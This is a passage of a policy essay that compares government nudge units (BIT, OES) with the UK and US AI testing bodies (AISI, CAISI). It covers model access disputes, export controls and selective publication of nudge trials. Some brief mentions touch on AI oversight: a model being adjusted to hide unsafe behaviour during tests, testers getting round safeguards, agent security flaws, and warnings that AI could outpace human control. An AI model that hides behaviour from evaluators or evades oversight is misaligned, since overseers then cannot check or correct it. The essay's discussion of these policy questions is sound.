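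Halpern made the remark about herd immunity, and he attended SAGE, the government's main scientific advisory group for the pandemic, but the public warning about fatigue came from Whitty. SAGE had a separate behavioural subgroup, made up largely of academics, and some of its members later said that the idea of fatigue had not come from them either. BIT's work at the time included online experiments on handwashing posters. None of this shows what Halpern told ministers in private. He both headed a part-private company and advised the government, so the public could not easily tell which role he was speaking in.

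### How the American team survived

The US team began with much closer ties to the White House than it has now. President Obama's *Executive Order 13707* (2015) encouraged agencies to find uses for behavioural science, test them where possible and recruit experts. The Social and Behavioral Sciences Team (SBST), under the president's science adviser, was to give them guidance, and the White House was to publish a report every year until 2019. The order provided no money, and nobody could enforce it in court.

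In June 2016, USAGov's *Meet the Social and Behavioral Science Team* placed SBST's staff within OES at the General Services Administration. That placement mattered when Trump became president in January 2017. Social Science Space's *And So Power Passes* described a behavioural science unit in the new White House as a remote prospect. SBST published no annual report after 2016, but OES continued both its own work and SBST's.

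In the Trump administration's budget documents for fiscal 2019, the Office of Management and Budget's *Building and Using Evidence to Improve Government Effectiveness* called OES a successful way to strengthen evaluation. It praised the team's low-cost tests of small changes, which used data that agencies already held, and its help for agencies with few evaluators.

Congress then gave evaluation a firmer legal basis with the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act), which requires federal agencies to assess their capacity for evaluation and appoint an evaluation officer. OES helped agencies carry out the new guidance, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Using Behavioral Science to Improve Federal Outcomes (Part IV)*. *Agency Details*, a page on the government's evaluation website, records that an OES director became the evaluation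 officer at the General Services Administration.

The cuts of 2025 were a harder test. The Data Foundation's *Evidence Capacity Pulse Report* (2025) reports that by March the federal aid agency and the Office of Personnel Management had lost their evaluation units, the Small Business Administration had removed all its evaluation staff, and the Social Security Administration had broken up its evaluation and data office. The Department of Education dissolved nearly all its research and evaluation units. OES's parent agency also shrank, with its buildings service falling from more than 5,600 employees to about 3,100 during 2025, according to Government Executive (2026).

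The Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) still exists. In November 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) listed it as the Evaluation Sciences Division, part of an Office of Evidence and Evaluation, and described it as the agency's central office for evaluation. According to the GSA page *OGP MD Evaluation Sciences Division (OES)*, "Office of Evaluation Sciences" is now officially a brand name. In June 2026 the office was recruiting and preparing to present work with the tax, social security and small business agencies, which shows that it still had a working team, though not necessarily one of the same size.

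The Office of Evaluation Sciences may have survived 2017, unlike the Social and Behavioral Sciences Team (SBST), because its plain name sounded less like an Obama project. But SBST was also attached to the White House, where a new president can most easily drop his predecessor's projects. Australia's BETA has kept "behavioural" in its name and stayed in the prime minister's department through the country's change of governing party in 2022.

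A plain name did not protect other American offices. In early 2026 the US health department began restructuring its Office of Planning, Research and Evaluation, which studies programmes for children and families. The Data Foundation's *Restructuring of ACF's Office of Planning, Research, and Evaluation (OPRE)* (2026) describes the office as non-partisan. Dozens of organisations signed a letter asking the department to stop. The New Republic's *The Trump Administration's War on Data Has Fresh Casualties* notes that Congress had not ordered the change.

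That case also suggests that a low profile is not enough to protect an evaluation office from cuts. The Roosevelt Institute observes that the initials of the main federal evaluation offices mean little to most Americans, yet officials cut several of them.

The Evidence Act cannot explain why OES survived in 2017, because it became law only in January 2019. It also did not save the evaluation units that closed in 2025, although their agencies had the same legal duties. The law requires agencies to evaluate their work but does not require them to keep a particular office. It may still have helped OES, because the office's director held a post that the General Services Administration had to fill.

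Cost may matter more than any of these. The health department's evaluation office had 120 federal staff and managed over $150 million a year in grants and contracts, which made it a large target. OES charges its partners and borrows many of its people. Its first 100 projects drew 139 team members from 83 institutions, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *What leads to a successful evaluation?*. Closing it would save little, and an administration that talks about efficiency can use its work. The loss of evaluators elsewhere may have made OES more useful, although the projects it was presenting in 2026 could have started before the cuts.

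OES had all these features, so its survival does not show which of them mattered. It may also have survived by luck. Separating these explanations would require knowing whether officials considered closing OES in 2025 and, if so, why they decided against it.

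## How AI evaluation bodies gained influence, and who controls them

BIT, the British nudge unit, earned its influence over two years with tax letters and estimates of savings. AISI, the British AI evaluation body, began with a prime minister's backing, £100 million of public money and promises of access from three leading AI companies. AISI now clearly influences what British ministers say and plan, but there is less evidence that its tests change what companies release. The biggest interventions in releases during 2026 came from the White House and the US Commerce Department, and it is unclear how far either relied on state testers.

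### How AISI reached the Cabinet Office

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set up an AI taskforce modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. A month later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic came to Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak asked them why they had signed a declaration comparing the risks of AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test their latest models before release. Sunak later recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even the three executives, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, he announced that Britain would have an AI Safety Institute.

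BIT and AISI both started as small teams sponsored by a prime minister, but BIT had to earn back ten times its cost within two years or close, while AISI was justified by the dangers of AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' ability to build powerful systems had outpaced their ability to make them safe, and that the first step was to understand the risks better. It is hard to put a value in pounds on preventing an attack, so AISI avoided the pressure that led BIT to make generous claims about savings. But this also makes it harder to tell whether AISI is succeeding.

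Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access", and his officials then had to work out what that meant. They first asked for the models' weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and a company's most valuable property. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then want the same. The British officials realised that they could run their planned tests by exchanging text with the models, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that making it had been a mistake.

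AISI still had to test models on their makers' own computers, and a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. The testers used harmless substitutes instead, such as asking for detailed laboratory advice about a safe virus to find out whether a model could give the same help with a dangerous one. TIME reports that officials came away thinking it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing access.

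In May 2024 a House of Commons committee found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and it asked the next government to name any developers that had refused (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The same MPs praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team, according to Research Professional News. Access then seems to have improved. AISI tested 16 models in its first year, and by October 2025 the total was more than 30, according to a ministerial answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

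Sunak lost the 2024 election, but the new Labour government kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its reputation rose sharply in April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Within about a week, ministers cited the testing in a warning to British companies (Jarvis, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, 2026). Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that many other countries wanted to learn from AISI (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

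In July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister. Shortly before, Manthorpe had reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not one of his priorities. A new leader with little interest in the subject can end a small expert team, as happened to the behavioural adviser in France. Instead, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced on 22 July that Burnham would break up the science department and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, closer to the centre of power. At the end of November, AISI's website still described it as part of the science department.

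The move puts AISI at the centre of government, where BIT spent its first four years. It also creates a conflict. The Cabinet Office now leads on getting the civil service to use AI, and a new AI Taskforce beside the prime minister is responsible for realising AI's benefits for growth. The department that wants officials to adopt these models therefore also houses the people who look for their dangers. BIT had no such conflict, because nobody in the Cabinet Office was promoting the old tax letters it tried to improve.

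Jade Leung was AISI's main link to the prime minister. She was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI at the same time. In September 2026 she gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons and became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Her earlier double role resembled that of David Halpern, who ran BIT while advising the government. Such an arrangement gives a technical team direct access to senior decision-makers, but makes it hard for outsiders to separate the team's findings from one person's political advice. Peter John counted low staff turnover among the reasons for BIT's success, so losing one of its founders as a full-time employee may also weaken AISI.

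### The directors' letter of November 2026

AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and the government published the four-page letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages aloud to a parliamentary committee (transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In the first, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They added that it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. In the second, they wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

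The directors also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham told the committee he wanted to start a new conversation about AI, and set out four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Humans should keep control of AI at every level. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage the risks. Governments should seek the greatest benefit from AI while preventing its dangers.

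The letter probably gave official backing to a decision that Burnham had largely made. It arrived only a day before he spoke, and he said he had taken considerable advice beforehand. He mentioned talks with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which had told him that intervention was needed. He also cited a jump in AI-assisted cyber-attacks. More of these had been reported to Britain's cyber security centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The letter still had real influence, because a prime minister who wants to make an alarming statement needs somebody credible to quote.

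The letter also went beyond what AISI can test. AISI can measure how long a hacking task a model can complete, and Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024. But the directors had to rely on expert judgement about whether humans will lose control of future systems, because no test can measure that. They said how uncertain they were, which was more careful than BIT's early publicity had been about much easier questions.

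### How CAISI lost ground in Washington

The American body started at the same time as AISI, with about a tenth of the budget. TIME reported that it worked from mouldy offices in Maryland and Colorado. Its prospects were still good because most of the leading developers are American. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before release. In a national security memorandum that October, President Biden made it responsible for safety-testing new frontier models and directed it to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations.

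Donald Trump's election put all of this in doubt. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main point of contact in government and put it in charge of unclassified evaluations of national security risks.

The two AI institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names within about four months of each other, and both survived. The change may have helped, as a plain name may have helped the Office of Evaluation Sciences when the White House's behavioural team disappeared, but both are guesses. CAISI was also useful to an administration that disliked regulation, because it could test models without power over the companies that made them.

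Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, after weeks of infighting over how strict the new system should be. The order required several agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. It assigned classified benchmarking (standard tests that use secret information) to agencies other than CAISI.

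This took little from CAISI, whose 2025 remit already covered only unclassified work, but it ruled out the larger role proposed in Biden's memorandum. The most sensitive evidence about hacking or biological weapons is likely to be classified. If CAISI does not run the tests that produce it, officials deciding what to do about a dangerous model may have better evidence from elsewhere. AISI has so far avoided this split because its teams have combined AI researchers with national security officials from the beginning.

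CAISI now has to compete with other parts of the US government to be the body that decision-makers listen to. No nudge unit had quite this problem. When BIT tested a tax letter, HMRC had no secret second trial whose results could overrule BIT's.

### Did testers drive the American interventions of June 2026?

Two events that month offer a way to judge whether state testing influences major decisions.

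Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, citing national security. Bloomberg reported that the order barred Anthropic from providing its latest models to any foreign national. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers. Customers regained access on 1 July. In the House of Lords, one member said that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act.

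CAISI and the officials who run export controls are both part of the Commerce Department, so a worrying test result could have reached those officials quickly. The timing makes it less likely that a test result prompted the order. Pre-release testing is meant to find problems while the company can still delay the launch, and this order came three days after the launch. Someone could have discovered a new danger in those three days. The government's public reason, national security, is consistent with either explanation.

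A minister told the Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of very few organisations able to test Mythos and Fable before their launch, and that it had used this access to look for risks (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Whatever AISI found, Anthropic launched the models and the British government did not stop it. Another country's decision later cut off access to the models, including for British users. In July the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had reported on AISI's access problems in 2024, concluded that Britain could lose critical technologies even through the actions of its allies, according to MLex.

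Later in June, two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company did not want this to become the long-term arrangement and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

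Testing seems to have mattered more here. The White House had been able to preview what the model could do. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The same person said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. So someone's assessment of the model's abilities affected the release. But the request came from the White House, and Lutnick's wish for such wide approval suggests that CAISI's view alone would not have been enough.

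The two cases suggest that the American government will act forcefully on dangerous capabilities, and that its specialist testing body is at most one of several bodies influencing its decisions. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has called the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement. If that is right, evaluation will matter more because officials will need grounds to approve or refuse, but CAISI will not necessarily do the evaluating.

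### The developer as a fourth party

The four controls that shaped nudge units also apply to AI testing bodies. The main difference is that a private company now holds one of them, and that company has its own interests and often answers to a foreign government.

| Control | AISI | CAISI | What developers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | Ministers set the remit, and AISI designs the tests | The Commerce Department sets the remit, and the White House divides work between agencies | How deep the access goes, which limits the tests that are possible |
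| Who grants access | Developers, though the White House can ask them to refuse | Developers, under voluntary agreements | Which models to share, and how early |
| Who pays | The British government | The US government | Nothing directly |
| Who can close the body | The prime minister | The administration, or Congress through the budget | Nothing directly, though a testing body without models has little to do |

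Ministers have already used their control over what AISI studies. In 2023 the government's founding paper for the institute included biased advice and the promotion of radical views among the harms that AI might cause. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they told Parliament that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. Their statement instead listed weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The team may well have spent most of its time on these from the start, but the founding paper had also listed bias.

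Kyle, then science secretary, wrote in a letter about the narrower remit that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. AISI can therefore still study uncomfortable subjects such as loss of control, which its directors wrote about in a 2026 letter. Chater and Loewenstein feared a worse position for nudge units, whose ministers might never ask about the measures that mattered most.

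Developers also affect which questions AISI can answer, even if it chooses them freely. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that greater confidence that a dangerous behaviour is absent would take far more resources, and that with AISI's current level of access, some of the experiments could only be done inside the companies.

The AI bodies are more financially independent than some nudge units. Unlike OES, which relies largely on fees from those it tests, AISI and CAISI do not depend on fees from the developers they test, so a developer cannot punish them by declining to commission another test.

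Companies can also offer jobs. AISI pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, and recruits from the same small pool of experts as the companies it tests. Sunak, who founded the institute, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* recorded that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector while in office. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair called this a clear conflict of interest. Neither appointment shows that a company influenced an AISI test. But officials who might want such a job later have a reason to stay on good terms with the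 companies, and a tax authority could offer BIT's staff nothing comparable.

AISI has no law of its own to protect it from closure. Burnham abolished its parent department with an announcement, and he could have abolished AISI in the same way. Parliament can question AISI, but even that took some effort. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. AISI did appear before the committee on 13 October, after representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

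Of the controls on BIT and AISI, access differs most. BIT also needed permission to run its trials, but a department that refused to cooperate would have had to explain itself to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, who chaired BIT's board. A prime minister's support therefore helped BIT a great deal. It helps AISI less, because Burnham cannot give orders to a company in San Francisco, while the US president can at least make requests that such a company finds hard to refuse.

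### Seventeen days without access

In early September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The model was apparently Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made available only to a set of American organisations.

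On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham met Trump at the United Nations in New York the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had approached OpenAI in June. A British official confirmed the report on 25 September (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

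A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with what happened in the spring, when AISI had Mythos before release, unless American testers had seen it even earlier.

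Anthropic appeared to have complied, and said it was working with the US government to expand access to more partners as quickly as possible. OpenAI declined to comment. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news the next day, without immediate comment from Trump's representatives or the two companies. The administration had other reasons to appear more cooperative at the time. On 9 October its AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents.

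Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The real interruption was probably longer, since Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 some weeks before Politico's story. The reversal also let the companies share their models again but did not require them to.

The practical damage depended on the model. Once a company puts a model on general sale, AISI can test the public version like any other customer. For Opus 5.5, AISI would have lost time and special access, such as a version with the safeguards switched off. Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Britain, so AISI could not test it at all. Restricted releases are most likely for the most dangerous models, so a tester that relies on companies' goodwill risks losing access to the models that most need testing.

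In September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to keep their models from AISI, an ally's testing body, though nobody suggested that AISI had done anything to offend either company. No department ever refused to work with BIT on the orders of a foreign government. The closest comparison is a federal agency that declines to work with OES, but that agency would be protecting its own programme.

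### Have state tests changed any products?

British ministers say they have. Narayan told Computer Weekly that AISI works directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before models come into wide use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the science department's annual report for the claim that AISI's pre-release tests had found dozens of vulnerabilities.

A vulnerability that AISI has "identified" and reported to a company may not have been fixed, just as the savings that the government said BIT had "identified" may not have been made. In both cases, somebody else still had to act.

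Companies do sometimes act on what government testers find. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the session. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. It also said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to changes. In the same month Anthropic reported that it had restructured its safeguards because government testers had found a way around them. These accounts are probably reliable, because although a company has some reason to exaggerate how well it works with governments, it has less reason to invent flaws in its own products.

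Other tests seem to have changed less. When AISI tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch, it found no previously unknown significant risks, according to two people who spoke to TIME. Joint British and American tests of a version of Claude found that users could "routinely" get round its safeguards, and Anthropic released it anyway. That may have been reasonable if the model was not capable enough to do serious harm, but it shows that a bad result for the safeguards does not by itself stop a launch.

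All the documented changes are repairs to safeguards or security, and none is a delayed release. Research on American cities may explain why. Cities adopted a nudge far more often when it altered a letter they were already sending than when it required a new one. Repairing a safeguard is similar, since companies already have engineers doing that work every week. Delaying a launch would upset customers and investors and disrupt the company's timetable. If the comparison holds, state testers should expect companies to accept small technical fixes readily and to resist larger demands, however strong the evidence.

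Testing this idea would require a list of every weakness state testers have reported and what each company did about it. DellaVigna and colleagues could run such a test for nudges because they knew about all 73 trials, including the failures. AISI often discloses neither its results nor the companies' responses, to protect security and commercial secrets. The known successes are therefore mostly those that companies and ministers chose to talk about.

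AISI's effect on the government is easier to see. Its test of Mythos led to the ministers' letter to businesses, and its measurements of hacking ability appeared in a statement to Parliament. Those documents may have persuaded some companies to improve their security, but that would not make the model safer.

### Should access be compulsory?

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. It had not introduced them by November 2026, when the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI security. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, and the second was the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models.

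The committee argues that goodwill cannot guarantee the things that matter most, because a company can refuse access before release, keep quiet about an incident, or ignore AISI when the two disagree about whether a model is safe. The events of September were a clear example of refused access. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data policy, had praised AISI's technical skill but found it disconnected from regulatory action, so Britain could identify a risk but not prevent it. The institute wanted a separate regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and step in when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

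A legal power to compel access to models would also change how AISI behaves. Irving told TIME that AISI wants to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this is hard to avoid under a purely voluntary system. A tester with guaranteed access could criticise a company without worrying about being refused its next model. OES's publication rules give it some protection of this kind, but its partners can still withdraw, so compulsory access would give AISI more independence than any of the three nudge units has had.

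The first argument for staying voluntary is what AISI has already achieved. Sunak obtained his promises of access in a single meeting, and passing a law would have taken much longer. AISI then had access to both Mythos and Fable before release, which few other organisations had. The committee itself acknowledged that voluntary cooperation had made AISI's work possible and wanted to protect it.

Voluntary access can also be deeper than access required by law. Lawmakers would struggle to define in advance everything that AISI asks companies for, such as conversations with the companies' own testers, and any definition would soon be out of date. A company that cooperates only because it must is likely to hand over what the law specifies and refer further questions to its lawyers. Staff who trust AISI's testers may volunteer information that AISI didn't think to request.

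A British law might not work, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's legal reach, as the committee recognised. Britain could still make access a condition of selling a model in the country. But a company caught between a British law and a White House request might launch later in Britain, or not at all. That would leave AISI with nothing to test and British users without the product. The EU is a larger market and already has such powers, so its experience should show whether companies comply or stay away.

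The government has not committed itself. When a member of Parliament complained that voluntary commitments were not enough, a minister replied that existing rules cover AI where people use it, and that new powers would extend to chatbots (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). Neither point addresses testing a model before release. Narayan (2026) wrote in a letter to the committee's chair on 23 September that the government was considering the full range of possible interventions.

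The two cases are partly compatible, because a law could create a power to demand access and leave it unused while companies cooperate. The companies would then have a reason to keep cooperating, and a stronger justification to give any foreign government that asked them to stop. Giving the power to a separate regulator, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes, would also let AISI's testers stay on friendly terms with the companies' engineers. In September 2026, such a law would have forced the companies to choose between two legal or political risks, whereas under the voluntary system they risked very little by refusing AISI. It would not have guaranteed access, because a determined White House could probably still have won.

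## What happened to nudge trials that found no effect

A testing body with all the access it needs can still mislead people if it publishes only its more impressive results. Nudge units had a reason to publish selectively because they needed willing partners.

The best evidence on what nudge units did with null results comes from two American units that shared their records with researchers. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected the results of every trial that OES and BIT's North American office ran between 2015 and July 2019. On average the nudges worked, but their effects were much smaller than those reported in academic journals. Most of the difference seems to come from null results that never appeared in the journals.

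### The full record of two American units

DellaVigna and Linos started with 165 trials involving almost 37 million people. They left out trials that did not assign people at random, had no clear control group, offered money, or measured anything other than a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone paid a bill. They also excluded default changes, because the units had tested only two. That left 126 trials of 241 nudges, involving about 23 million people. BIT's office had run 78 of these trials and OES had run 48, but the OES trials covered over 90 percent of the people.

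For comparison, the researchers used 26 trials from academic journals, which tested 74 nudges and involved about 505,000 people. They took these trials from two existing literature reviews, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing convenient examples, and applied the same exclusions.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who did the desired thing without the nudge | 26.0 percent | 17.3 percent |
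| Average effect of a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Median effect of a nudge | 4.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Median number of people who got each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect that the median test had an 80 percent chance of detecting | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

The nudge units' average effect of 1.4 percentage points is small but almost certainly not due to chance, since its standard error is 0.3 points.

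A minority of successful trials pulls the average up. In the best-fitting statistical model, 78 percent of the trials came from a group with an average effect of about a third of a point, and the rest came from a group averaging about five points. Half of all the nudges had a measured effect of half a point or less. With the units' typical precision, a real gain of half a point would produce a statistically significant result only about four times in ten. Null results must therefore have been common, and the units could have withheld many of them.

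The nudge units kept records of these trials, with occasional lapses. The *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) describes one nudge whose result was reported only as not statistically significant. The researchers could not find the effect size, so they counted it as zero.

DellaVigna and Linos knew of academic papers on only 16 of the 126 trials. In an earlier version of the study, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) found that statistically significant results were overrepresented among those 16. But their average effect was 0.97 points, slightly below the average for all 126, so the choice of which trials to write up had not made nudging look more effective than it was. The researchers attributed this to the trials' large samples and to how little their effects varied. The same kind of selection exaggerated effects far more in the journals, where samples were small.

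### The arithmetic of selective publication

Selective publication means releasing some results and withholding others according to what they show. How much this changes an average depends heavily on the size of the trials.

Suppose a nudge truly raises the share of people who pay a bill by 1.4 percentage points. A trial will rarely measure exactly 1.4, because by chance one group will include a few more people who would have paid anyway. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Now suppose journals publish only positive results that pass this threshold.

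If the measured effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the true effect μ, with standard error σ, the average published effect is:

μ + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = 1.96 − μ/σ

Here a is the distance from the true effect up to the threshold, in standard errors. φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of a. So 1 − Φ(a) is the share of trials that get published.

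A trial with about 330 people in each group has a standard error of roughly 3 points. The true effect is 1.4 points, but a result has to exceed 5.9 points to pass the threshold. In the formula, a is 1.49, φ(a) is 0.131 and 1 − Φ(a) is 0.068, so the average published effect is 1.4 + 3 × 0.131 / 0.068, or about 7.2 points. Only 7 percent of the trials are published, and on average they overstate the effect fivefold, even if every researcher analysed the data honestly.

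With about 12,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and the threshold to just under 1 point, which is below the true effect of 1.4 points. Now a is −0.84, φ(a) is 0.280 and 1 − Φ(a) is 0.800, so the published average is 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.280 / 0.800, or about 1.6 points. Four in five trials are published, and their average only slightly exaggerates the true effect.

If journals published everything, the average would be 1.4 in both cases. Small trials' estimates are further from the true effect, but they err in both directions, so the errors cancel out. Low statistical power does not bias an average by itself, but it makes the bias from selective publication much larger.

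In practice, journals publish some null results. If they also published one in ten of the results that miss the threshold, the published average for the small trials would fall from 7.2 to about 3.6 points, still two and a half times the true effect.

### Why the journals' average was so much higher

To check whether trials that found no effect were missing from the journals, DellaVigna and Linos compared how many published results fell just above and just below the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96 standard errors from zero. Because many papers test several nudges, they used only the strongest result from each paper. That result was between 1.96 and 2.96 standard errors from zero in nine papers, and between 0.96 and 1.96 in only two. Such a sudden drop below the threshold is hard to explain unless researchers or journals were holding back results that fell short. The nudge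 units' results showed no such drop.

The smaller trials published in journals also reported larger effects than the bigger trials did, as expected when null results go unpublished. The nudge units' trials showed no clear pattern of this kind.

The researchers then fitted a model to the journal results and estimated that a paper without any significant result was about a tenth as likely to be published as a paper with at least one. Correcting for this lowered the journals' average from 8.7 points to 3.9, so selective publication accounted for 4.8 points, or 66 percent, of the 7.3-point gap between the journals and the nudge units. With a second version of the model, which also allowed for differences in the kinds of nudge, they estimated the share at 77 percent. They summarize it as about 70 percent.

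Differences between the nudges explain most of what is left, about a fifth of the gap. In the journals, 28 percent of the nudges involved speaking to people face to face, compared with under 1 percent in the nudge units, and face-to-face nudges had larger effects. Having academics on the team made little difference. OES trials with university faculty averaged an effect of 1.0 points, about the same as OES trials in general.

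DellaVigna and Linos also used the model to simulate the results readers would have seen under different conditions. In the table, small trials are the size of those in the journals, and large trials are the size of those the nudge units ran.

| What readers would see | Average, if nudges worked as well as those in journals | Average, if nudges worked as well as the units' nudges |
|---|---|---|
| All results, large trials | 3.8 points | 1.4 points |
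| All results, small trials | 3.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Selected results, large trials | 6.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Selected results, small trials | 7.3 points | 3.4 points |

If the nudge units had run small trials and published as selectively as the journals did, their nudges would have seemed more than twice as effective as they were. With large samples, selective publication would still have exaggerated the effects, but by less.

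The 70 percent figure is imprecise. The two estimates behind it have standard errors of 26 and 19 percentage points, and the evidence of missing results comes from only 26 papers. The 2020 version of the study concluded that selective publication, made worse by low statistical power, could account for the whole gap. A safer conclusion is that selective publication explains most of it.

Some of the journal results were also wrong. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on their blog Data Colada, read the papers with the largest effects. The top three effects, gains of 43 to 51 points, all came from one experiment in a Swedish supermarket, in which a person dressed as an employee told shoppers about organic bananas. The experimenters compared these shoppers' purchases with the previous week's sales instead of using a randomly assigned control group. The fourth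 largest effect came from a researcher whom Cornell University had found guilty of misconduct, including falsifying data. The seventh, recorded as 27 points, should have been about 5.

In their *Response to "Meaningless Means #2"*, DellaVigna and Linos wrote that they were "horrified" and accepted most of the criticism. They checked 15 more papers and found one that they would rather have left out. Removing the three cases in the blog post lowered the journals' average from 8.7 points to 6.4, and the gap with the nudge units from 7.3 points to 5. They did not recalculate how much of the smaller gap comes from selective publication, so the 70 percent figure is still based on the uncorrected data. The nudge units' average of 1.4 points does not depend on the journal papers.

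### The dispute over whether nudges work

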